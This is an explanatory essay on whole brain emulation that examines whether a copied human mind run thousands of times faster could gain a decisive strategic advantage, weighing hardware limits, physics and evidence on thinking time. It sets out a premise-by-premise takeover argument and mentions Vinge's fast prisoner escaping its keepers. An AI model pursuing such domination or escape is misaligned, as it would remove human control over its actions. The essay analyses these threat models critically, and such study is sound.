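# Human minds copied onto fast hardware: decisive advantage and control

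## The thought experiment and the argument built on it

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology, still hypothetical for humans, that would scan a person's brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. Scientists and futurists have written about it since the 1970s, mostly as a way to escape death. A program can be moved to a faster machine, though, and a copied person who thinks thousands of times faster than everyone else might gain a great deal of power over them. The thought experiment is about how much power one such copy could gain.

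The simplest version involves one person. A laboratory scans an engineer's brain, builds a working model from the scan and runs it on a computer. The program has the engineer's memories, skills and habits, and it answers questions as the engineer would. Someone then moves it to hardware that runs it ten thousand times faster than the living brain, so it experiences more than a year for every hour that passes in the laboratory. The copy is no cleverer than before, and it has as many good ideas and makes as many mistakes per hour of its own experience.

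### What counts as a copy

An *emulation* is software that reproduces a particular brain's internal workings closely enough to behave as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes this from a *simulation*, which can match a system's outputs by any means. An emulation has to produce those outputs by going through the same internal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail.

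In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1986) described a device that is, by that definition, a simulation. A person wears a small computer like a pair of glasses for most of a lifetime. It watches, listens and learns to predict its owner's every response, until it can fool the owner's friends on the telephone. It might mimic the owner superbly, but it would have only the record of old responses to draw on when given a kind of problem the owner never met. An emulation would work through the problem the way the owner would have. This section's thought experiment is about new work, so it needs an emulation.

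Zanichelli and colleagues require a brain emulation, at minimum, to model nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the connections between them, distinguish types of cell, and run on the timescale at which neurons fire. As of 2025, neuroscientists were gathering enough data to attempt this for fruit flies and larval zebrafish, but were far from having enough for humans.

None of this requires anyone to understand how the engineer thinks. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared the job to porting software, or moving a program to a new language or type of machine. A programmer who knows the original language can port a program without knowing how the whole program works. Hanson argued that a team could likewise reproduce a brain's behaviour without understanding its larger organisation, if it had good models of small units such as synapses and cells and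 a full record of how that brain connects them.

People new to the story often ask whether the copy would be conscious and whether it would really be the engineer. The argument about power doesn't depend on either answer, because a program that behaves as the engineer would can do the engineer's work. Moravec held that a person is a pattern and a process, so a faithful copy is as good as the original, at least until the two have lived apart for a while and become different people. Hanson observed only that the copy must act as if it feels, since it acts like the original brain.

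### Two clocks

*Subjective time* is time as the emulation experiences it. The *speedup factor* is subjective time divided by the calendar time that passes outside, so an emulation that experiences ten years in one calendar year has a speedup factor of 10. The remaining calculations need only multiplication, and they are worth doing because the literature on fast minds contains many vivid scenarios that nobody seems to have checked with arithmetic.

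| Speedup factor | One-metre fall (0.45 seconds) | Eight-hour working day | Calendar month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 seconds | 3.3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 7.5 minutes | 11 months | 83 years |
| 10,000 | 75 minutes | 9 years | 830 years |
| 1,000,000 | 5 days | 910 years | 83,000 years |

The best-known illustrations come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Milan reprints in *On the potential of superfast minds*. Bostrom writes that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Both figures are about right. A book that takes a person ten hours to read would take the emulation 3.6 seconds, and a four-hour afternoon would give it about four and a half years of subjective time.

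Then a friend drops a teacup, and Bostrom's fast mind, running at ten thousand times human speed, watches it fall towards the carpet for "several hours", which is too long. A cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre (the square root of 2 × 1 / 9.81), which the emulation would experience as about 75 minutes. For the fall to last three subjective hours, the friend would have to drop the cup from nearly six metres up, or the emulation would have to run at about 24,000 times human speed. The error doesn't weaken the argument, because 75 minutes is still a strangely long time for a cup to fall. A more telling detail is that the emulation uses the time to order a replacement cup, which would take 27 subjective years to arrive if a courier brought it the next day.

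Bostrom's other large figure is that an emulation sped up by a factor of a million could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Eight hours times a million is about 910 years, so Bostrom has rounded up by a tenth. His figure assumes that the emulation keeps human habits and spends most of its time asleep, eating or on holiday. If it could work without a break, the same eight million hours would amount to 4,000 working years of 2,000 hours each, and Bostrom's figure would be far too low.

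A mind this fast would find an ordinary body frustratingly slow. Hanson's remedy is to shrink the body, since smaller limbs can move back and forth more quickly. He gives the example of a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall, with a brain and limbs some 260 times faster than ours. It would use about 16 watts and glow in the air. The mind could instead live in virtual surroundings that run at its own speed, or stay in a fixed computer and control machines from a distance.

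### Faster, more, or better

Bostrom's book distinguishes three ways a mind could surpass people. A *speed superintelligence* can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* is a group of ordinary minds large and well organised enough to far outperform any existing group. A *quality superintelligence* thinks better than humans, whether or not it also thinks faster. The entry *Quality superintelligence* on the EA Forum, a discussion site, adds that such a mind must be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

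*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence using the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. If a cake normally takes an hour, a baker working ten times as fast finishes one in six minutes. Ten ordinary bakers finish ten cakes in an hour but have none ready after six minutes, unless they find a way to divide up the work on a single cake. A great baker may also need the full hour, but makes a cake the others could not make even after a year of practice.

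The guide's second example is closer to thinking. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching in parallel would be only a little faster than one, because each still has to do the whole search and the gain comes from whoever happens to be quickest.

The engineer's copy, running at 10,000 times human speed, is an example of speed superintelligence alone. If the laboratory makes a thousand copies and organises them well, it may have a collective superintelligence instead, or both kinds at once. If it edits the copy to reason in ways the engineer never could, it is attempting a quality superintelligence, and the result is no longer quite the engineer. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually build the others, so they have the same "indirect reach", though their "direct reach" differs because each suits different tasks. The fast copy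 might therefore spend its extra centuries making itself more than human.

### Where the idea came from

Arthur C. Clarke wrote fiction about minds in machines some years before any scientist proposed them. The physician George M. Martin made an early non-fiction proposal in a short 1971 paper, which *First mind uploading proposal, 1971* (Prisco, 2010) quotes. Martin assumed that science would one day read out the information in frozen brains into computers far more capable than neurons, and he expected the resulting people to contribute to culture at rates beyond anything then imaginable. Speed was therefore part of the proposal from the beginning, though Martin didn't estimate how fast these minds would run.

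In Moravec (1978), *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a surgeon, probably a machine, opens a conscious patient's skull and studies a clump of about a hundred neurons. The surgeon writes a program that does what the clump does and gives the patient a button to switch between the two. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the clump and goes on to the next, until the whole mind is running on a computer beside the operating table. The computer's "speed" control stays on "slow" during the operation to keep in step with the remaining brain. Afterwards the patient turns it to "fast" and thinks a thousand times faster than before. The patient can also make one or a thousand copies of the mind.

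A later version, Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, contains what looks like the origin of Bostrom's teacup example. While an object falls, a mind running at a thousand times normal speed has time to consider whether to catch it and perhaps to solve its equations of motion. For such a mind, a one-metre drop would last about seven and a half minutes, long enough for someone good at mechanics to solve the equations. Moravec proposed this speedup as a way for people to keep up with intelligent machines, and barely considered that one person might use it to get ahead of everyone else.

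In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its keepers and concluded that it would find a way out. Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weak superhumanity" and was not very impressed by it. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, and he illustrated the difference by asking whether a thousand years of life as a very fast dog would add up to one human insight. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind. He also guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. This is a generous estimate, because at a speedup factor of a million, the mind would experience three weeks as more than 57,000 years.

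Hanson, writing a year later, thought copying would matter even more than speed and pictured an economy of competing emulations. But Hanson also expected some emulations to run much faster than others, and said this might create strong hierarchies, with some like "gods" compared with the rest.

Bostrom's first version is a message to an internet mailing list, Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, which keeps Vinge's distinction and the example of the dog. "Weak superintelligence" is a person's brain run on a computer at, for example, a thousand times its biological speed. Bostrom was already unsure whether the line between weak and strong was clear. By 2014 he was calling the weak kind speed superintelligence and the strong kind quality superintelligence, and had added a third kind, collective superintelligence. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied the speed figures to minds that are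 not copied from anyone's brain. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a web supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts machine superintelligences at 10,000 times human speed or more.

### From a fast copy to a decisive lead

The 2014 book also named the outcome that worries people. It called a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete domination of the world a *decisive strategic advantage*. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether a lead is decisive depends on the competition, so a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A speedup factor therefore cannot be decisive in itself. A copy running at 10,000 times human speed has an enormous lead over ordinary people but none over another copy with the same speed and resources.

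*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* breaks Bostrom's broader argument about machine intelligence into numbered premises. The narrower argument that a scanned engineer could gain a decisive advantage can be broken down the same way, and it needs six premises.

1. A computer can run a scan of a human brain as a working copy of that person.
2. The copy can run far faster than a living brain.
3. Speed and copying multiply the useful work that the copy does.
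4. That work converts into influence over people, for instance through money, inventions, persuasion or force.
5. No rival can match the copy, or stop it, in time.
6. The copy's own wishes then decide what happens.

If all six are true, a single copied person could end up in charge of the world.

The first two premises are technical and concern how much detail a scan must capture, how much computation a brain needs, and how fast physics and engineering allow it to run. The middle three are economic and strategic, and better brain scanners would not settle them. Whether more thought means more useful work depends on the kind of work, as the example of the courier with the teacup suggests. Whether work brings influence depends on what other people will pay for, believe or obey. Whether anyone can catch up depends on how soon a second laboratory has its own copy and on who controls the electricity.

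The sixth premise is mainly psychological. The scanned person's wishes may be a poor guide to what the copy wants after a few subjective centuries. Moravec expected a mind running at a thousand times normal speed to start changing itself almost at once, first by making itself slower to get bored, because waiting for everything else might otherwise be unbearable.

The premises can also fail separately, with different results. If the copy doesn't run fast, the laboratory can still duplicate its engineer, and the copies can do some of the extra work together. If rivals can keep up, the result is something like Hanson's crowd of competing emulations, in which the first copy may be rich without being in charge. If only the last premise fails, the lead is just as large, but it belongs to the copy's *host*, the person or organisation that owns or operates the hardware it runs on.

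## How fast a copied brain could run

By December 2026 no laboratory had copied any animal's brain well enough for the copy to behave as that animal would. The engineer's emulation therefore depends on forecasts that scanning and modelling will one day work on people and that the resulting program will run faster than a person thinks. Work on small animals gives some evidence about the first forecast. Evidence about the second comes from measurements of large brain simulations, from arithmetic, and from the limit set by the speed of light.

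### From worms to people

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had a map of the connections between them, called a *connectome*, since 1986. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most advanced worm models, BAAIWorm. It simulates 136 of the neurons in fine detail and drives a virtual body with 96 muscles, which wriggles in a zigzag towards a chemical. The model does not sleep or learn which smells go with food, as a living worm does. It also represents worms in general rather than one particular worm, which matters because up to half of the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals another) can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

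Predicting a worm's brain activity is hard too. One team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could forecast the activity for up to about 20 seconds. Based on the team's scaling figures, forecasting about two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

The fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and a complete connectome. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems ran a model of the fly's brain inside a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model came from a 2024 paper and only the link to the body was new. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that Eon's fly cannot form memories because the model has no rules for changing its synapses.

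A newer map, of a male fly's entire central nervous system, set off a craze in September 2026 for connecting it to video games, a robot and a cryptocurrency trading account. The map covers about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) wrote, "We have not uploaded flies." He checked the demonstrations whose source was available and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that seemed to play a rhythm game had overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw.

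No one has yet mapped all the connections in a mouse brain. The largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and when it was first released, reviewers had fully corrected the reconstructions of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that scanning a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce at least 2 zettabytes of data, or two billion terabytes. Finishing the scan in a decade would take about 30,000 current electron microscopes.

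In May 2026 the Allen Institute in Seattle, whose investigator Anton Arkhipov co-wrote that survey, reported scientists' estimates that full emulations of a larval zebrafish and a fruit fly were three to eight years away, and a human emulation probably a few decades away. It added that a human emulation would need something like an entire data centre.

The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports on a 2026 review which argues that the main barrier is measuring one person's brain completely enough, so computing power may not be the hardest part. The review is about "digital twins", models that keep tracking a living patient, so it also asks for repeated measurements over the years. The engineer's laboratory needs only one scan, and can take it from a dead brain. But it then has no original to check the copy against, so the model must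 already contain the correct rules for how a brain changes.

### Frozen synapses

Neuroscientists don't know most of those rules. They have good equations for how a neuron behaves over milliseconds, as inputs raise the voltage across its membrane to the threshold at which it fires a spike. They also have workable models of how a synapse weakens or strengthens over a few seconds. Their models are much weaker for learning, which takes place over minutes, hours and weeks as synapses change strength, grow and disappear. The most detailed imaging methods destroy the tissue, so researchers can image a given synapse only once and can't observe it changing.

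Zanichelli and colleagues calculate the hardware needed for two kinds of human brain model, one simple and one moderately detailed. Neither includes long-term changes in the synapses, and they point out that neither could form new memories.

Frozen synapses would severely weaken the argument about speed, because the copy could not form lasting memories. If it ran at 10,000 times human speed for an hour, it would experience more than a year and remember almost none of it. It could hold a conversation, solve a short problem, or leave notes for itself, as people with severe amnesia do, but it would never get better at anything. All of Bostrom's examples of long intellectual work, such as the doctoral thesis written in an afternoon, assume a mind that can build on what it learned earlier.

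Learning rules that are slightly wrong might be harder to deal with than missing ones, because the copy could seem normal in its first hour and then drift away from the engineer's character over subjective months. A laboratory can't detect that drift with a quick interview. It also can't expect the copy's neurons to fire exactly as the engineer's would have, because small errors grow. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) found that coarse time steps in one large simulation put neurons' voltages off by about 5 per cent after one second, and that the errors tended to grow over longer runs. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom proposed the more sensible test of accepting any error smaller than the brain's own variation when it repeats the same task.

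Premise 1 could still be true. Scientists lack measurements and models, and the learning rules are probably much the same from one person to the next, so they might have to work those rules out only once. But no one has yet shown that a copy of a particular worm or fly learns as the original did, which would be the first real test of the premise.

### A chip's speed is not a mind's speed

The usual argument for enormous speedups compares the components of brains and computers. Bostrom's 2014 book compares a neuron's peak rate of about 200 spikes a second with a processor running at two billion cycles a second, a ratio of ten million. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, while light travels at 300 million metres a second, 2.5 million times faster.

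Yudkowsky and Soares give a more cautious version in another web supplement to their book, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*. Suppose a computer needs 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single spike. A transistor that switches a billion times a second could then do the work of a million spikes per second. A fast neuron spikes about 100 times a second, so the computer would be 10,000 times faster. They explain that the 1,000 figure is not a prediction of how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would take. They also describe a simpler machine, with the rules for each neuron hard-wired into its circuits, but concede that it could not learn.

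These ratios become speedup factors only if every neuron has its own hardware. A brain's 86 billion neurons all work at once, but on an ordinary computer each chip has to simulate many neurons in turn. If 20,000 chips simulated a whole brain, each would have to do the work of 4.3 million neurons, and also fetch data from memory and wait for messages from the other chips. The speed of each chip is therefore a very poor guide to how fast the copied brain would run.

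In 2021 a Japanese team simulated 68 billion neurons of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, on a supercomputer with 82,944 processors. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. Lu and colleagues later simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,012 graphics chips. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, 79 seconds when they fired 15 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second.

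The last figure is the source of the often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time. It understates the program's speed at typical baseline rates, which are between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second in human recordings. But the program also had an easier job than an emulation would. It advanced in one-millisecond steps, ignored the delays in signals between neurons and left out learning. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* adds that the program's makers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, five to ten times too few. The longest run covered about five minutes of brain time, which would take ten hours to compute at 1/120 speed.

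Another paper on the same system, *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), reported that no existing technology could run a realistic simulation of nearly the whole human brain faster than real time. To run 10,000 times faster than real time, the program would have to be more than a million times faster than it was with neurons firing 30 times a second.

### The budget for one time step

With good software, an emulation on current chips could run at most about five times as fast as a human brain, according to a rough 2026 estimate made with a lot of help from an AI model. The estimate starts from the more detailed of Zanichelli and colleagues' two models and adds learning. Each step involves only simple arithmetic, so readers can see where the answer comes from and where it might be wrong.

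A neuron's voltage changes so quickly that the program must recalculate it every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times per subjective second. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so the steps must run one after another, even with extra chips.

The number of chips depends on memory. A human brain has perhaps 170 trillion synapses. At 16 bytes each, their current state fills 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The extra variables for learning roughly double that to 5 petabytes, and storing some numbers less precisely reduces it to about 3.5. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 3.5 petabytes would need about 44,000 H100s. The estimate ranges from 10,000 to 40,000, with a central figure of 20,000. The lower numbers come from deleting the weakest half or more of the synapses, and nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still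 works properly after that.

The calculation also relies on *event-driven* software, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives and then works out how the synapse changed since the last one. A synapse that receives one spike a second can therefore be skipped in 9,999 steps out of 10,000. If the chips had to read every synapse at every step, they would have to move 27 exabytes of data a second (an exabyte is a thousand petabytes), which would take about nine million H100s. Zanichelli and colleagues expect large savings from event-driven software, but warn that the savings shrink in dense networks with high firing rates.

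Each step simulates 0.1 milliseconds (100 microseconds) of brain activity, so the machine must finish it within 100 microseconds to run at human speed, or within 100/*N* microseconds to run at *N* times human speed.

With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons. A neuron needs about 345 arithmetic operations per step, so each chip must do about 1.5 billion, which takes 11 microseconds at 130 trillion operations a second. At a speedup factor of 5, each step must finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for the synapses and for messages between chips. At a factor of 10, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is less than the neurons alone need. At a factor of 100, the limit is 1 microsecond, about the time one message takes to cross the network and come back.

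Even five times human speed looks too high, given the estimate's own figures for memory traffic. Each spike that reaches a synapse makes the chip read and rewrite about 64 bytes. With half the synapses deleted and the rest each receiving one spike a second, each of the 20,000 chips would have to move about 270 gigabytes a second to run at human speed. An H100 can move about 3,000 gigabytes a second at best, and may manage only 10 to 30 per cent of that when the data is scattered across its memory. This would limit the emulation to between one and a little over three times human speed.

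### What could raise the limit

The estimate assumes that all the chips must wait for one another at every step, which seems too strict. Signals between distant parts of the brain take milliseconds to arrive. If the shortest delay between two regions is 1 millisecond, the chips that run them can complete ten steps before either needs the other's output. At 100 times human speed, that delay lasts 10 microseconds, enough for several round trips between the chips. They would run out of time only at about 1,000 times human speed, when the delay has shrunk to the time one round trip takes.

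Neighbouring neurons are more of a problem. If a brain is divided into 20,000 equal cubes, each is about 4 millimetres wide. Neurons on either side of a cut may be a fraction of a millimetre apart and affect each other within a single step, so the chips running adjacent pieces must communicate constantly, although the laboratory can place those chips next to each other.

The estimate also assumes the minimum number of chips needed to hold the synapses. A host that cared more about speed than money could use ten times as many. Each chip would then have 430,000 neurons and process them in 1.1 microseconds, and memory traffic per chip would also fall tenfold. If messages could be delivered fast enough, the copy might run at tens of times human speed. The limit of about five times human speed therefore applies only to the cheapest machine that would work.

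The estimate could also be far too high, because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. The 2008 roadmap gave a range of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations a second for a human brain. The model behind the estimate needs about 10<sup>19</sup> before any shortcuts. If a faithful copy had to track individual molecules, current chips could not run it at any useful speed.

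Much less computing power might suffice. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith judged that about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would probably be enough to match what the brain does, if one knew how to program it. A laboratory could try to reach that figure by training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. But to imitate how the engineer's opinions change over ten years, the network would need examples of such changes, and an emulation running at about human speed would take years to produce them. The smaller network might also be a simulation of the engineer rather than an emulation, in which case it might, like Moravec's computerised glasses, fail on problems the engineer never met.

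*Neuromorphic* chips are a more direct route to high speed. They give each simulated neuron its own circuit, or something close to it, which makes the comparison between transistors and neurons more meaningful. The BrainScaleS-2 chip from Heidelberg University imitates neurons with analogue circuits that run about 1,000 times faster than biology. It has 512 neurons and about 131,000 synapses, so a human brain would need 1.3 billion chips. Intel's Hala Point system is far larger, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and Intel says it can run all of them at 20 times the speed of a brain. The neurons in both machines are much simpler than the ones in the estimate, but they show that artificial neurons can run much faster than real ones, at least in networks much smaller than a human brain.

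### Three metres of light

However fast chips become, signals still have to travel between parts of the machine, and they cannot go faster than light.

If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel between two parts of the engineer's brain, it must arrive within 10 nanoseconds in an emulation running at a million times human speed. Light travels 3 metres in that time, so the chips that run those two parts can be no more than 3 metres apart. The same calculation works for any speedup factor.

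| Speedup factor | Time allowed for a 10-millisecond signal | Greatest distance at light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 milliseconds | 600 km |
| 1,000 | 10 microseconds | 3 km |
| 10,000 | 1 microsecond | 300 m |
| 1,000,000 | 10 nanoseconds | 3 m |

Real machines would have to be smaller than 3 metres. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, notes that signals in optical fibre travel at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, which reduces the limit to 2.1 metres, and switches along the way add further delay. The assumed delay of ten milliseconds is also lenient, because the brain is about 17 centimetres long and its fastest fibres could carry a signal from front to back in 1.4 milliseconds. To match that delay at a speedup factor of a million, the machine would have to fit within about 40 centimetres.

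Light travels about 2.5 million times faster than signals in the fastest nerve fibres, but that ratio would work as a speedup factor only for a computer the size of a brain. In a building 100 metres long, signals have to travel about 600 times farther than they do in a head, which cuts the advantage to about 4,000 times. The speed of light would still not prevent a data centre from running the engineer thousands of times faster than a person, and it hardly matters at a few times human speed.

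### How far physics goes

Sandberg reviews the limits on computing speed more generally. The most extreme limit comes from quantum mechanics, which sets a minimum time for any system to change from one distinguishable state to another, depending on its energy. A one-kilogram computer that used all its energy for computing could perform about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second, but its matter would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang, so it is not a practical way to run a copied brain.

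For ordinary matter the limit is much lower. Above about 10<sup>15</sup> changes a second, the energy involved exceeds the strength of chemical bonds and molecules start to break apart. Sandberg concludes that computers switch about 100,000 times more slowly than this limit. That leaves room for faster switching, but this again applies to individual components, not the whole computer. Signals between components already travel at close to the speed of light, so a faster computer has to be smaller.

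Heat limits how fast a copied brain could run. Twenty thousand H100s at full load use about 14 megawatts. If they could run a brain at 5 times normal speed, running it a million times faster than normal at the same energy per operation would take 2.8 terawatts, which is most of the electricity the world generates. A brain is far more efficient and runs on about 20 watts, but a machine with the same efficiency would still need 20 megawatts to think a million times faster. To keep every signal on time, the machine should be about as small as a head, and no known cooling system could stop an object that size from vaporising at that power. If the machine were spread over a few cubic metres, the heat would be easier to remove, but doing so would still be very hard.

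The outside world would also look dark to such a mind. Sandberg points out that a fast sensor collects less light in each sample. At 10,000 times human speed, a camera in a normally lit office would receive so little light per subjective moment that the room would look grainy and about as dim as a moonlit field. The engineer's copy would need either very bright lamps or long exposures.

Premise 2 is therefore physically plausible. Nothing known rules out a 10,000-fold speedup, and a million-fold speedup may be possible for a compact machine with a circuit for every neuron and exceptional cooling. Engineers cannot yet build a machine that reaches either speed. On 2026 chips, the first human emulation would probably run at one to a few times human speed, or a few tens of times human speed if its host paid for many more chips.

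Nobody will have a human brain scan to run on the chips of 2026. Over the past two decades, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the peak arithmetic speed of hardware has tripled every two years, while the rate at which it moves data has grown 1.6-fold within memory and 1.4-fold between chips. Data movement limits how fast an emulation can run. Twenty more years at the two slower rates would make it about 110 times faster within memory and 30 times faster between chips, and a machine that manages a few times human speed today might then manage a hundred times human speed. These trends may well not last that long. If they do, the speed of the first copied engineer will depend a good deal on how late the scan arrives, because chips will keep improving while researchers work on the brain.

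## What more thinking time achieves

At 10,000 times human speed, the engineer's copy gets about nine subjective years in an eight-hour working day. Premise 3 is that this time turns into useful work. For a single copy, that depends on whether a person achieves more by thinking for longer, and on how much of a job consists of thinking.

### Fast dogs and fast people

Vinge's example of a sped-up dog is the usual reason to doubt that more time can make up for a limited mind. A dog that lived for a thousand years would still not understand what a prime number is. Vinge allowed that a dog might do better if someone "cleverly rewired" its brain before speeding it up, but most of the improvement would then come from the rewiring.

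*Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997) proposes a way round the problem, at least half in jest. A trainer teaches twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, a simple abstract device that can carry out any computation given enough time and tape. Coloured lights show each dog what is on the tape, and the dog responds by pushing with a paw. Someone then copies the poodles' brains into an enormous computer and runs them there. Dogs get bored and make mistakes, but not all at the same moment, so the majority's answer counts and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. If the program on the tape simulates a human genius, the dogs together perform feats of genius.

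The dogs do the work of transistors without understanding the computation, and the intelligence is in the program. But a person with enough paper, time and patience can also carry out any computation, so they could in principle work through every step of a much better mind's thinking.

Simulating a better mind by hand would be hopelessly slow in practice. Suppose a brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match a human brain, and a person works through them at one a second. Simulating one second of the better mind's thinking would take 32 million subjective years, or 32 calendar years if the person ran at a million times human speed.

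People can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet engineers design aircraft with millions of parts because they write down partial results, use mathematics that makes hard steps routine, and build tools to do the rest. Extra thinking time is worth far more to a person than to a dog, because a person can accumulate a thousand years of progress in this way and a dog can't.

Some problems may remain unsolved however much time the engineer has. A discovery may require a connection that this particular engineer would never notice, and running the same mind faster doesn't remove its blind spots.

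### Two hours, two days, seven years

Chess provides some of the clearest data on thinking time, because a computer can grade every move. In 2003 the psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program to count serious errors by the same 23 grandmasters in slow tournament games and in rapid games. They made about 7 serious errors per thousand moves in the rapid games and about 5 in the slow ones, so having several times as long to think removed roughly a quarter of the errors.

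Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon had found an even smaller effect in 1996. They studied matches in which Garry Kasparov played several strong opponents at once, which left him much less time for each move. He performed like a player rated about 100 points lower. That is a modest drop, since a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score only 64 per cent. Gobet and Simon concluded that a grandmaster's strength comes mostly from recognising familiar patterns, while Chabris and Hearst gave more weight to calculation.

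Thinking longer brings a poor return partly because the possible sequences of moves multiply with each move ahead. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves further ahead (two by each player) by brute force takes 35<sup>4</sup>, or about 1.5 million, times as much work. A million-fold speedup wouldn't quite be enough. Grandmasters reject most moves at a glance, so they can look further ahead in the same time, but each extra move still takes several times as much work as the one before.

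These studies measure only time at the board, but a copy would also have time to practise. Kasparov could play well at a glance because of decades of study. At 10,000 times human speed, a copy could fit ten years of study into about nine hours, if its synapses can change as it learns.

Researchers have also given people and AI agents equal time on longer jobs. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. METR got the 32-hour figure by combining separate attempts, so it shows the value of several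 fresh starts but is weak evidence of what one long effort would achieve.

PaperBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tested more sustained work. The task was to reproduce the results of recent research papers from scratch. On three papers, OpenAI's model o1 led for about the first day before machine-learning researchers overtook it. The researchers' best attempts reached 41 per cent of the available marks after 48 hours, against 27 per cent for o1.

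Those AI results are out of date, because by September 2026 groups of agents could make progress on a single mathematical problem for days. The human results still apply to the engineer's copy, which thinks as people do. People kept improving for as long as anyone measured them, which was only two days.

For longer periods, the nearest thing to evidence comes from individual careers. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after working on it for about seven years, mostly alone. A copy running at 10,000 times human speed could do seven years' thinking in six hours. Albert Einstein spent about thirty years looking for a unified theory of physics without finding one, partly because physicists had not yet discovered many of the facts it would have to explain. The same copy could do thirty years' thinking in just over a day and still fail because it lacked the necessary facts.

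Wiles's first proof also had a serious gap, which emerged when another mathematician checked it. Wiles needed about another year and a former student's help to repair it. A fast copy working alone would have no colleague who could keep up. It would have to wait weeks or months for someone at ordinary speed to read its proof, or write the proof in a form a computer can check.

### The part that does not speed up

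In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a task that the processors can share. The rest takes as long as before and soon accounts for nearly all the time. Similarly, a fast mind speeds up only the part of a task that consists of thinking.

Let *f* be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and *s* the speedup factor. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, the thinking now takes *f*/*s* and everything else still takes 1 − *f*. The project therefore finishes sooner by a factor of

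1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

| Share of time spent thinking | *s* = 10 | *s* = 100 | *s* = 10,000 | *s* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 99 times | 100 times |
| 99.99% | 10 times | 99 times | 5,000 times | 9,900 times |

Suppose the engineer normally needs two years to develop a new pump, and spends 90 per cent of that time thinking and the other 73 days waiting for parts and running tests. At a million times human speed, the copy does all the thinking in 57 seconds. The pump is ready after 73 days and 57 seconds, about a tenth of the usual time. If nobody pauses the copy during the 73 days, it experiences them as 200,000 years.

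The physical limit on how fast a brain can run barely matters for a project like the pump, because extreme speeds matter only for work that is almost pure thought. A speedup factor of 100, which chips might reach after another twenty years of steady progress, already makes the pump project 9.2 times faster. A further ten-thousandfold increase in speed raises that only to 10.

How much extra thinking time achieves depends heavily on the field. In the passage that Milan reprints, Bostrom describes a mind on fast hardware writing a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. That is believable in philosophy, but a thesis in cell biology would also need experiments on cells, which faster thinking does not speed up.

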